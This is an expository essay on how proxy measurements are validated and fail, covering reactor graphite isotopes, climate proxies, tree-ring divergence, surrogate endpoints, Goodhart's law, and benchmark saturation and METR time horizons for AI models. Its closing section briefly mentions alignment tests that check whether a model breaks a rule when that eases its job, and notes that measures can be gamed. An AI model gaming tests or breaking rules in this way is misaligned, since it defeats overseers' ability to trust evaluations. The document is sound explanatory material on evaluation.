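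Natural boron has 0.248 atoms of boron-10 for each atom of boron-11. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons readily and boron-11 hardly at all, so after a fluence Φ

ratio = 0.248 × e^(−σΦ),

where σ, the cross-section, measures how readily a boron-10 nucleus absorbs a neutron. Gesh (2004), in *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer*, applies this to a sample from BEPO, an early British research reactor. The measured ratio was 0.0261 and σ was 2.83 × 10⁻²¹ square centimetres, which gives

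Φ = ln(0.248 / 0.0261) / (2.83 × 10⁻²¹) = 8 × 10²⁰ neutrons per square centimetre.

A more detailed computer model gave about 10 × 10²⁰ from the measured ratios, which agrees with the peak value in a separate compilation of data on the reactor.

Boron stops being a usable proxy after a few years in a powerful reactor, because too little boron-10 is left to measure. For long-running reactors, analysts can instead use titanium-48, which absorbs neutrons about 500 times less readily.

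### The trial at Trawsfynydd

*Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2002) describes the method's first full-scale test, which took place between 1995 and 1997 on a reactor at Trawsfynydd, a nuclear power station in Wales that was being dismantled. The operator, Nuclear Electric, gave the American team the reactor's design and operating history but withheld its plutonium records until the team had made an estimate.

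The team measured the titanium isotopes in 90 small samples of graphite from known positions in the core. A model of the fuel and the surrounding graphite converted each sample's isotope ratio into grams of plutonium per centimetre of the neighbouring fuel. The edge of the core has about a quarter as many neutrons as the centre, so the team fitted a smooth curve through the 90 values to estimate the values in places it had not sampled. It then multiplied the average by the total length of fuel to get the total plutonium.

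The estimate was 3.63 tonnes, with a standard error of 5.2%, or about 0.19 tonnes. *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2014) reports that the operator's records showed 3.633 tonnes. The earlier paper reported that the estimate and the records agreed to within 0.3%.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate* stresses that the team did not know the declared figure. This matters because such an analysis involves many choices. For example, titanium was so scarce in the graphite that the measured ratios were biased and needed a statistical correction. An analyst who knew the declared figure could have favoured a correction that produced it, even unintentionally.

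The agreement was unusually close, since a sound method with a standard error of 5.2% would come within 0.3% of the truth only about one time in 22. So the trial does not show that the method is accurate to 0.3%, and the calculated 5.2% is a safer guide. Wood and colleagues also mention that at Hanford, the main American plutonium site, losses in reprocessing made production figures uncertain by 1 to 2%. If the Welsh records were no better, their uncertainty was larger than the 0.3% difference between them and the estimate.

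The result is still strong evidence that the method works. Suppose a worthless method were equally likely to give any answer from zero to twice the true value. It would come within 0.3% about three times in 1,000, compared with 46 times in 1,000 for the sound method, so the likelihood ratio is about 15. This ratio somewhat overstates the evidence, since a reactor's power history already gives a rough idea of its plutonium production. A harder test would have withheld that history too. Wood and colleagues calculated that 30 well-placed samples would give a standard error of 7% with very little operating information, but that figure comes from a model.

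### From one reactor to others

The team wanted a method for Russia's 13 plutonium production reactors, which also have graphite cores. In several of them, accidents have leaked cooling water into the graphite. The water could have brought in fresh impurities with natural isotope ratios, and plutonium estimates based on samples from those places would then be too low. Operators also replaced the graphite sleeves that lined the fuel channels, so a sample taken from a sleeve by mistake would cover only part of the reactor's life. The Welsh trial tested neither problem. Wood and colleagues wanted a further trial on a Russian reactor because all the sources of error can occur together only in a full trial.

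Adding up the estimates for several reactors can reduce the percentage error. If 13 reactors have similar output and each estimate has an independent standard error of 5%, the error of the total is about 5% / √13, or 1.4%. But the estimates may share some error, because the reactors have similar designs and would be analyzed with the same laboratory methods. Suppose each 5% error combines a 3% error common to all the reactors with an independent 4% error (3² + 4² = 5²). Only the independent part averages out, so the error of the total is √(3² + 4²/13), or 3.2%.

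A test on a research reactor in Michigan showed how much a common error can matter. Cliff, Frank and colleagues measured boron and chlorine in samples from five points along a metal plate beside the core. They then used a model of the reactor to estimate how much energy it had released since the plate was installed (*Isotope Ratio Method Analysis of the Ford Nuclear Reactor*, 2005). The operating record showed about 4,800 megawatt-days.

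| Position along the plate (cm) | Estimate from boron (megawatt-days) | Estimate from chlorine (megawatt-days) |
|---|---|---|
| −23.2 | 4,794 | 4,741 |
| −10.5 | 5,231 | 5,223 |
| 0 | 5,762 | 5,915 |
| 10.5 | 6,014 | 6,044 |
| 23.2 | 5,881 | 6,060 |

The two elements agree to within about 3% at every point, but their average is 16% too high. Both estimates relied on the same reactor model, which left out how the operators had arranged the fuel, so the model's errors shifted both estimates in the same direction. The reactor released only one amount of energy, so every point along the plate should have given the same figure. The estimates rose along the plate instead, which was stronger evidence of a problem than the agreement between elements was of accuracy. Cliff and colleagues planned to improve the model with more operating data.

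Ground truth can also be uncertain. Reid and colleagues tested uranium impurities as a proxy by placing ten graphite samples in a research reactor at the University of Missouri, with metal wires to measure the neutron fluence. The wires gave values 1.4 to 1.9 times those reported by the reactor's operator. The measured plutonium ratios matched the calculations better when the team plotted them against a uranium ratio from the same graphite than against the wires' readings. The team suspected the wires because the neutron flux varied steeply along the samples. That is plausible, but two ratios from one sample can agree even if the fluence is wrong.

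Two of the ten samples did not fit, and the team excluded them as contaminated. Excluding data that do not fit usually weakens a test, but the team had a good independent reason, since unused graphite of the same type, from the same store, already contained traces of uranium that had been in a reactor.

By 2014, nobody had formally used the method to verify a country's declaration. Rademacher and Göttsche (2024) return to Trawsfynydd in *Forensic Measurements for Nuclear Archaeology*. They simulate many possible operating histories and use several isotope ratios together to infer when a reactor ran and at what power, as well as its total output. The plutonium figure for Trawsfynydd is now public, so a comparison with it can no longer be a blind test.

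### Two unknowns in one shell

No operator kept records of the ancient oceans. Much of the evidence for their temperature comes from foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures that build shells of calcium carbonate. Researchers measure the ratio of oxygen-18 to oxygen-16 in the shells and express it as a difference from a standard:

δ¹⁸O = (ratio in sample / ratio in standard − 1) × 1,000, in parts per thousand (per mille).

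Shells that form in colder water contain slightly more oxygen-18, by about 0.22 per mille for each degree. The composition of the seawater matters too. Water molecules with oxygen-16 evaporate more easily, and those with oxygen-18 tend to rain out before the air reaches the poles, so the snow that builds ice sheets is rich in oxygen-16. When the ice sheets grow, the sea is left with more oxygen-18. Cooling and growing ice therefore both raise the ratio in the shells:

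change in shell = change in seawater − 0.22 × change in temperature.

Suppose the shells in a column of seabed mud show a rise of 1 per mille. If the seawater did not change, the temperature fell by 1 / 0.22, or about 4.5 °C. If growing ice caused half of the rise, the cooling was about 2.3 °C. If ice caused all of it, there was no cooling. The same reading is consistent with several states, as with the water gauge at Fukushima. *Global and regional temperature change over the past 4.5 million years* cites this mixture of temperature and sea level as a reason the shell record alone cannot explain how the climate changed.

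The magnesium in the same shells supplies a second equation. Foraminifera take up more magnesium relative to calcium in warmer water. A common calibration for species that live near the surface is

magnesium / calcium = B × e^(0.09T),

where T is the temperature in degrees Celsius and B depends on the species. The ratio therefore changes by about 9% per degree. If it fell by 19% while the oxygen ratio rose by 1 per mille, the cooling was

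ln(1 / 0.81) / 0.09 = 2.3 °C.

Cooling of 2.3 °C, at 0.22 per mille per degree, accounts for about 0.5 per mille, and the change in the seawater accounts for the other 0.5. Because the seawater's share is calculated by subtracting the effect of cooling, an uncertainty of 1 °C in the magnesium temperature makes that share uncertain by 0.22 per mille, nearly half of its value.

Magnesium has its own confounders. Seawater's ratio of magnesium to calcium changes over millions of years, and shells that partly dissolve on the seabed lose magnesium, making the water seem colder than it was. These problems have little to do with ice volume, so magnesium still provides new information. But a burrowing worm that carries shells into an older layer of mud causes errors in both proxies, as does misdating the layer.

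Turning the seawater's share into an amount of ice takes another assumption, because the ice's isotopes depend on how cold it was when the snow fell. Clark, Shakun and colleagues (2025) allow for this effect in *Global mean sea level over the past 4.5 million years* and estimate that sea-level peaks between 4.5 and 3 million years ago were up to 20 metres above today's level.

### Holding back part of the record

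Researchers can compare proxies with thermometer readings from the past century and a half. The National Research Council's *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006) describes the usual method for proxies that give a value each year, such as tree-ring width. Researchers split the thermometer record into a calibration period and a validation period. They fit a straight line between proxy and temperature in the calibration period, use it to estimate temperatures in the validation period, and compare the estimates with the thermometer readings.

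Two common scores compare the prediction errors with those of a simple guess. The reduction of error (RE) uses the average temperature of the calibration period as the guess, and the coefficient of efficiency (CE) uses the average of the validation period:

RE = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − calibration average)²

CE = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − validation average)²

Both sums cover the validation years. A reconstruction scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it does no better than the guess. CE is the harder test because no constant guess fits the validation years better than their average.

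The two scores can disagree sharply. Suppose the calibration average is 14.0 °C and the actual temperatures in four validation years are 13.4, 13.6, 13.3 and 13.7 °C, with an average of 13.5. A reconstruction predicts 13.6, 13.4, 13.5 and 13.5. Each prediction is wrong by 0.2 °C, so the squared errors add up to 0.16. The squared differences from 14.0 add up to 1.10, and those from 13.5 to 0.10. Therefore

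RE = 1 − 0.16 / 1.10 = 0.85, and CE = 1 − 0.16 / 0.10 = −0.6.

The reconstruction correctly shows that the validation years were about half a degree cooler than the calibration years, which raises its reduction of error (RE) score, but it misses every rise and fall from year to year, which lowers its coefficient of efficiency (CE).

A high reduction of error (RE) score is useful if the aim is to reconstruct slow changes, but it may rest on a single shift between two periods, which any proxy that drifted in the right direction could match by luck. Bürger (2007), in *On the verification of climate reconstructions*, tested how much the score depends on the choice of periods by recalculating it for many different splits of about 130 years of data. He found that earlier RE estimates of around 0.5 for Northern Hemisphere reconstructions were outliers and that about 0.25 was more realistic.

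When temperature changes slowly, a validation period also contains fewer independent tests than years, because a warm year tends to follow a warm year. If each year's error has a correlation r with the previous year's, n years contain about as much information about the average as n(1 − r) / (1 + r) independent years. With r = 0.6, a 50-year validation period is equivalent to about 12 independent years. For changes that take a century, the whole thermometer record contains only one or two examples. The National Research Council regards this shortage as the most critical limit on validation.

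A good validation score applies only to the conditions of the test. The method assumes that the relation between proxy and temperature is linear and was the same in earlier centuries. Extending the line to proxy values outside the calibration range requires a scientific reason, since no thermometer readings support it there. The relation can also change after a successful test, as it did for some tree rings that stopped tracking temperature in the twentieth century.

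### Climates with a known answer

Because the thermometer record is short, researchers can test their methods on a simulated climate, where they know the temperature everywhere for as long as the simulation runs. The National Research Council describes experiments by Eduardo Zorita, Hans von Storch and colleagues with a climate model called ECHO-G. They took the model's temperatures at the places where a well-known study had used real proxies, and added random noise to make artificial proxies. They then used these to reconstruct the average temperature of the Northern Hemisphere and compared the result with the model's average.

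The reconstructions came out too flat, and more noise made them flatter. A simple case shows why. Let an artificial proxy equal the temperature's departure from its average plus noise, and let the noise vary as much as the temperature does. Half of the proxy's variation is then noise, so the line that gives the smallest errors multiplies the proxy by

temperature variance / (temperature variance + noise variance) = 1/2.

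If a proxy's noise variance equals its temperature variance, the reconstruction will on average show a period that was 1 °C colder than average as only 0.5 °C colder. If the noise variance is three times as large, it will show 0.25 °C. A graph that joins such a reconstruction to modern thermometer readings therefore makes past temperatures look less variable than they were. Other methods can recover the full size of the variations, but they make the individual estimates less accurate.

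Another useful test is to run the method on random data, because a method that finds a trend there may also exaggerate one in real data. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick showed that one way of condensing many proxies into a few combined series could create a trend from random data. The procedure measured each series relative to its average in the calibration period, then gave the most weight to series whose level in that period happened to differ from their level in the rest of the record.

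Both experiments test the statistical method, but neither can show that real tree rings respond to temperature. The artificial proxies follow temperature because the researchers designed them to, with noise that was random from year to year. Errors in real proxies can persist for decades, and a method that passed the simulated test may give wrong results when they do.

### Proxies with different physics

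Another check compares proxies that depend on different physical processes. Cold water dissolves more krypton and xenon than warm water, so a cooling ocean takes these gases out of the air. Bubbles in polar ice preserve old air, and its composition gives the average temperature of the whole ocean without relying on shells or living things.

With this method, *Evolution of mean ocean temperature in Marine Isotope Stages 5-4* finds that by a cold period about 70,000 years ago, the ocean was 2.7 ± 0.3 °C colder than in the present warm period. At 0.22 per mille per degree, such cooling should have raised δ¹⁸O in shells by about 0.6 per mille. If the shells showed a smaller rise even though the ice sheets had grown, at least one of the proxies would be wrong. The test is one-sided, because growing ice could explain a larger rise. The paper concludes that cooling can explain most of the rise in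 δ¹⁸O during the preceding stage, so ice need not have contributed half, as it did in the example above.

Clark, Shakun and colleagues (2025), in *Mean ocean temperature change and decomposition of the benthic δ18O record*, compared estimates of how much the whole ocean warmed or cooled for each degree of change at its surface over the past 4.5 million years. Climate models, temperature proxies, and the separation of the shell record into its temperature and seawater parts all indicated that this ratio rose from about 0.5 to about 1 between 1.5 and 0.9 million years ago.

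The change in the ratio of average ocean cooling to surface cooling affects how much of the δ¹⁸O rise in seabed shells is attributed to ice. Suppose the surface cooled by 3 °C, shell δ¹⁸O rose by 1 per mille, and the seabed water cooled by the same amount as the ocean average. With a ratio of 0.5, the seabed water cooled by 1.5 °C, which accounts for 0.33 per mille of the rise and leaves 0.67 for ice. With a ratio of 1, it cooled by 3 °C, which accounts for 0.66 and leaves 0.34. A researcher who used the old ratio of 0.5 for the later period would attribute about twice as much of the rise to ice as they should.

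The three lines of evidence that Clark and colleagues describe as independent are probably not completely so. The models do rest on different physics from the shells, but the ratio's denominator is the change at the surface, so an error in the surface record would affect every line of evidence that uses it. Two caesium ratios from Fukushima have a similar limitation, since both depend on the same calculated reactor inventories.

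### A ranking of the evidence

A validation test is more convincing when a faulty proxy is less likely to pass it. The kinds of evidence can be ranked from strongest to weakest by this standard.

| Rank | Evidence | Example | How a faulty proxy could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A blind estimate that matches a trusted record | Plutonium at Trawsfynydd | Luck, if there is only one trial |
| 2 | Accurate predictions for several withheld periods | Tree rings and thermometers | A shared slow trend |
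| 3 | Agreement between proxies with different physics | Gases in ice and magnesium in shells | A common dating error or assumption |
| 4 | Recovery of a known answer from simulated data | Artificial proxies in ECHO-G | The simulation assumes that the proxy works |
| 5 | Agreement between proxies that share a model | Boron and chlorine in Michigan | An error in the model moves both |
| 6 | A close fit to the calibration data | Any fitted line | The researchers chose the line to fit |

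Testing a proxy against withheld periods of the thermometer record is weaker validation than a blind estimate because climate researchers usually know the record already. They can try several methods and keep the one that scores best on the withheld period, which makes that period part of the calibration.

The order holds only when the tests cover the conditions in which researchers will use the proxy. For an ocean 70,000 years ago, rough agreement between ice bubbles and shells from that time is better evidence than a close match to twentieth-century thermometer readings. For a Russian reactor with water-damaged graphite, even the Trawsfynydd result would be weaker evidence than a modest trial on a core with the same damage.

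## When does a validated proxy stop working?

The wood density of larch trees high in the Swiss Alps tracked summer temperature closely throughout the twentieth century. From 2010, according to *Revising Alpine summer temperatures since 881 CE*, it lagged behind the warming that thermometers recorded, so a researcher who validated the proxy in 2000 would have found nothing wrong with it.

A validated proxy can stop working when conditions change, when someone intervenes in the system, or when people start aiming for a good reading. Several proxies can also fail together if their errors share an unnoticed cause.

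### Trees that stopped following temperature

In cold places, conifers form denser wood in warm summers, so each ring's maximum density is a yearly proxy for summer temperature. In *Reduced sensitivity of recent tree growth to temperature at high northern latitudes* (1998), Briffa, Schweingruber and colleagues compared wood density at hundreds of northern sites with thermometer records. The two agreed well over large regions, but in the second half of the twentieth century wood density fell further and further below what the temperature predicted, a mismatch researchers call divergence.

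*On the ‘Divergence Problem’ in Northern Forests* (D'Arrigo, Wilson and colleagues, 2007) reviews the proposed causes of the weakening link between tree growth and temperature. One is drought, because trees need more water when it is warmer. In Alaska, the correlation between yearly changes in tree growth and in summer temperature fell from 0.62 in 1910–1969 to 0.31 in 1970–2002, while the correlation with rainfall rose. Another is warming past the temperature at which trees grow best. Trees at one site in the Yukon grew best when July averaged 12.4 °C, and summers there have been warmer than that since the 1960s, although a different correction of the local weather record shows less warming. Heavier winter snow in Siberia may have delayed the growing season. Pollution and cloud cut the sunlight reaching the ground by an estimated 4 to 6% between 1961 and 1990. Many of these changes happened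 in the same decades, so their effects are hard to separate, and D'Arrigo and colleagues doubt there is a single cause.

The mismatch can distort estimates for earlier centuries. Suppose a wood-density index normally rises by 1 unit per degree. During the calibration period the temperature rises by 1 °C, but because of divergence the index rises by only 0.5. The fitted line then assigns 2 °C to each unit. A medieval century that was 0.5 °C warmer than average will therefore appear 1 °C warmer, and recent warming will look less unusual than it is. A threshold would cause the opposite error, because trees that grow poorly in very hot summers could make a hot medieval period look cool.

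D'Arrigo and colleagues describe how Edward Cook and others checked in 2004 whether divergence had happened before. Cook's team divided 14 long tree-ring records into a northern and a southern group. The groups agreed fairly well back to medieval times and separated clearly only after about 1950, which suggests that the cause is modern and probably human. But 14 records is a small sample, and the medieval data come from few trees.

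Many researchers leave the recent decades out of the calibration. This avoids the bias but discards the warmest years, which are the best test of how trees respond to warmth. Another remedy is to use only sites without divergence. A reconstruction from 15 such records still showed warming of only 0.18 °C per decade between 1970 and 2000, compared with a measured 0.32 °C.

Some of the divergence came from the analysis. Wood density changes as a tree ages, so researchers fit a curve to each tree's record and remove it. This can also remove part of a real warming trend. In *Exorcizing Divergence in Tree‐Ring Density Along the Rocky Mountains*, Kunz, Torbenson and colleagues (2026) sampled trees of mixed ages at nine sites near the upper or northern limit of tree growth. They compared the 1998 curve with a newer one, and the original April–September season with the months that mattered most at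 each site.

| Method | Gap in the north, 1951–2020 (°C) | Gap in the south, 1951–2020 (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 curve, April–September | −1.49 | −1.14 |
| Newer curve, April–September | −0.90 | −0.38 |
| Newer curve, best months for each site | −0.33 | −0.12 |

The gap is how far the trend in the trees fell short of the trend in maximum temperatures. Kunz and colleagues chose the best months from year-to-year changes, after removing the long-term trend, so the choice was not fitted to that trend and could have widened the gap.

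The small gap in the south is less reassuring than it seems, because year-to-year agreement with temperature weakened there from the 1960s. Across the combined southern sites, that agreement was not statistically significant in the 1980s and 1990s. The largest shortfalls came during droughts. A proxy that matches a slow trend but misses the yearly changes may be responding to something else that rose over the same period.

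The proxy seems less likely to fail at colder sites. Kunz and colleagues estimate that most of the northern sites in the 1998 network were 1 to 5 °C warmer than theirs. Kirdyanov, Arzac and colleagues (2024) found in *Assessment of non-stationary tree growth responses in the forest-tundra and southern taiga* that Siberian larches in the world's northernmost forest still tracked summer temperature, while those more than 1,600 kilometres away in the southern taiga had largely stopped doing so. Both results fit the idea that the proxy works only where cold limits growth. Further warming could also remove that limit at sites where the proxy still works.

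### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat

Heart attack survivors are more likely to die suddenly if they have frequent extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, but did not know whether the drugs prevented deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in patients who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first tried encainide, flecainide and moricizine on 2,309 patients. In 1,727 of them (75%), one of the drugs suppressed the extra beats. The investigators then randomly assigned only those patients to a drug or a placebo, so if suppressing the beats saved lives, the benefit should have appeared in this group.

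The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide early because too many patients were dying. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* gives the final counts for these two drugs after an average of 10 months.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
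| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. Most of the extra deaths came from irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The investigators could not explain how this happened. A damaged heart may cause both the extra beats and sudden death. Suppressing the beats would then leave the damage in place, while the drug added a danger of its own.

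Medical researchers call a proxy of this kind a surrogate endpoint. In the year of the preliminary report, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition: a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. For deaths, this requires three things:

- **No bypass:** among patients with the same surrogate history, the death rate is the same whichever treatment they received.
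- **Prediction:** patients with different surrogate histories have different death rates.
- **No cancelling out:** the treatment's effects on the surrogate change the average death rate and do not offset one another.

A correlation between extra beats and death satisfies only the prediction requirement. In an invented case, untreated patients survive for 10 years minus one year for each extra beat per minute. They average three extra beats, so they live for 7 years on average. A drug reduces the average to one extra beat but has a side effect that costs every patient 4 years:

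average survival with the drug = 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 years.

Within each group, extra heartbeats predict survival perfectly. The drug improves this surrogate but still shortens life by two years, because its side effect affects survival without acting through the surrogate. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) calls this the surrogate paradox. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes a similar case outside cardiology, in which a drug for severe sepsis helped more patients out of shock within 72 hours but increased deaths.

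A surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Prentice's example is blood pressure, which might predict heart disease well enough to compare two blood-pressure drugs, but probably not two cholesterol drugs.

The no-bypass requirement is difficult to check. An analyst can compare treated and untreated patients who have the same surrogate value, but the two groups may differ in other ways. A patient who has few extra beats only because of a drug may have a sicker heart than one who has few without the drug. The results also depend on which measures and adjustments the analyst chooses. In *Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation with Causal Mediation*, Hoefen, Flanders and colleagues (2026) tested a brain protein as a surrogate in an Alzheimer's drug trial. Reasonable choices changed the width of the confidence intervals by a factor of up to 17.

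Agencies that assess treatments prefer evidence from many randomised trials, according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*. Analysts check whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the true outcome most. This tests the effect of intervening, which a correlation among patients does not. But it needs trials that measured both. A drug that works in a new way may also have a side effect that none of the earlier drugs had.

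Regulators sometimes accept weaker evidence to approve drugs sooner. The FDA, the American drug regulator, can grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* notes that later trials have sometimes failed to confirm the expected survival gain, or have contradicted it.

### When a measure becomes a target

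Volkswagen could sell its diesel cars only if they passed the laboratory emissions test, so it had a reason to improve the test result without improving the cars.

This is an example of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The more familiar wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, each of which needs a different remedy.

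| Variant | What goes wrong | Example | Possible remedy | Limit of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores partly reflect luck | Choosing basketball players by height alone | Adjust high scores towards the average | The ranking may stay the same |
| Extremal | The highest scores lie where the usual relation no longer holds | A wind gauge that reads too low in extreme winds | Stay within the calibrated range | Nobody may know where the relation ends |
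| Causal | An action changes the measure but not the goal | A teacher who raises grades without improving learning | Test the action in an experiment | The experiment has to measure the goal |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the measure | Volkswagen's software | Add unannounced or varied tests | The other side can adapt |

A score, like a climate proxy, can be noisy. If luck varies as much as ability, a high scorer's true lead over the average is typically only half the measured lead. Bayes' rule can correct for this, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes such regressional errors as the easiest of the four types of Goodhart error to beat. It describes extremal errors as harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

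El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount.

A measure can work well for moderate selection and badly for extreme selection, even if nobody cheats. Suppose 1,000 applicants have abilities spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a test measures each to within 1 point, but a clerk mistakenly adds 100 points to about one score in 1,000. An employer who picks at random from the top 100 scores gets an average ability of about 9.3. An employer who always takes the highest score gets an average of only about 7.3, because the clerk has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake, and a score with 100 extra points outranks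 every score without them. If the clerk made no mistakes, taking the highest score would give an average of about 9.9.

### Proxies that share an error

As with the estimates for several plutonium reactors, averaging proxies removes only the independent part of their errors. Suppose there are n proxies, each with a standard error of s, and any two of their errors have a correlation of r. When the errors are added together, each contributes s² to the variance, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

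variance = s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

If ten proxies each have a standard error of 10 and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the variance of their average is 100 × 3.7 / 10 = 37, so its standard error is about 6.1. If the errors were independent, it would be about 3.2.

| Number of proxies | Error if independent | Error if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
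| No limit | 0 | 5.5 |

The error never falls below s√r, about 5.5 here, however many proxies an investigator adds. Three independent proxies would have an error of 5.8, which is lower than the error from these ten.

The 1998 tree-ring study used 314 sites but applied the same type of curve and the same April–September season to all of them. Kunz and colleagues found that changing these choices narrowed the gap in both the north and the south, so the old method had biased the results for both regions in the same direction. Analysing more sites in the same way would not have removed that error.

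Agreement between proxies can hide a shared error, because an error that moves all of them together does not spread them apart. In the example with ten proxies, the typical spread between them would be

s√(1 − r) = 10 × √0.7 = 8.4.

An analyst who took this spread as each proxy's error and assumed the errors were independent would calculate an error of 8.4 / √10, or about 2.6, for the average, when the true figure is 6.1. With a correlation of 0.9, the analyst would calculate 1.0 when the true figure is 9.5, so a larger shared error makes the result look more precise.

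The direct remedy is to estimate r by checking whether the proxies err in the same direction in cases where the true value is known. This requires many such cases, and investigators often use proxies because they have few. The alternative is to combine proxies that rely on different instruments, models and physical processes. For the Michigan reactor, for example, a third estimate made without the reactor model would have been more useful than using the model to analyse a third element.

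Even a well-measured correlation can change in an emergency. The two channels of Fukushima's water gauge could have had nearly unrelated errors during years of normal operation, before the same heat made both read too high.

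## How do direct tests of AI systems fail?

The most direct way to find out what an AI model can do is to give it tasks and score the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a rule for scoring them. Alignment tests use a similar format to check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example whether it breaks a rule when that would make the job easier. These tests are direct instruments, and each way a radiation meter or a water gauge can fail has a rough counterpart in them.

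A model that its developer has withdrawn is the closest equivalent to a lost sensor. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, revised its set of tasks, it re-rated only 14 of the 33 models it had rated before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Outsiders can no longer test the withdrawn models, just as nobody can now measure the iodine-131 that fell around Chernobyl.

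### Benchmarks that run out of range

A benchmark saturates when the best models all score about the same and have little room to improve. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this in 60 text benchmarks, chosen mainly from the major developers' own reports. They compared the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the gap that chance could produce. If s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, written as fractions, and n is the number of questions, then

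noise = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

saturation index = e^(−x²), where x = (s₁ − s₅) / noise.

The index is 1 if the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues count a value of 0.7 or more as high. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88% on a benchmark with 400 questions. The noise is 0.095, so the gap of 0.04 is well within it, and the index is 0.84.

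Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a high index, including 14 at 0.9 or above. The count depends heavily on what the formula divides by. The textbook version divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a benchmark's size does not dominate the result. With n, the index in the example would be 0.03 instead of 0.84. The formula also contributes to their finding that larger benchmarks are less saturated, because the same two scores on 10,000 questions would give an index of 0.41.

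New benchmarks were not much safer from saturation than old ones. Of those less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Several common safeguards made little difference. The 8 private benchmarks, whose questions are kept secret so that models can't learn the answers in training, had about the same index as the 52 public ones, though such a small sample could have missed a modest benefit. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable, but they were 16 months younger on average. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice had limited effect. Benchmarks written by experts did hold up better than crowdsourced ones of similar age, though Akhtar and colleagues could not fully separate this from the effect of age.

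The comparison with a physical meter is inexact because the index does not show where the top of the scale is. If five models all scored 20%, the benchmark would count as highly saturated even though much higher scores were possible. Akhtar and colleagues call that stagnation, and a better model could end it. The needle of Gorbachenko's meter at Chernobyl stopped at a printed 3.6, so he knew the instrument had reached its limit.

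### Measuring ability in human time

METR measures models by their time horizon, a scale with no fixed maximum. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task that a model is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes.

METR gives the model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how often it succeeds at each. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. If t is the human time for a task and h is the time horizon,

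probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls. At t = h the probability is one half. With a horizon of 4 hours and β = 1, the model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

Determining the curve's position requires failures as well as successes. For example, a hypothetical suite consists of 30 tasks that each take a person 8 hours, and β is assumed to be known and equal to 1.

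| Tasks solved | Estimated time horizon | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 30 | 8 hours | 4 to 16 hours |
| 24 of 30 | 32 hours | 13 to 76 hours |
| 28 of 30 | 112 hours | 30 to 425 hours |
| 30 of 30 | None | 62 hours or more |

The interval widens because each remaining failure affects the estimate more. Solving a 16th task raises the estimate from 8 hours to about 9, but solving a 29th raises it from 112 hours to 232. In the last row, the suite has saturated and gives only a lower bound. In practice, β is also uncertain, which widens the interval further.

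In Time Horizon 1.1, METR raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or more in its suite from 14 to 31. The new tasks lowered the top of the interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But the interval for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, was wide again, running from 5 to 66 hours, because that model left so few tasks unsolved.

A second weakness is that the human times are often estimates. METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 long tasks. When METR revised its task suite, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. A time horizon therefore depends partly on the suite used to measure it, unlike a roentgen, which means the same on any meter.

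*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), METR's next update, used new and harder tasks. On tasks with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour for the best models of March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

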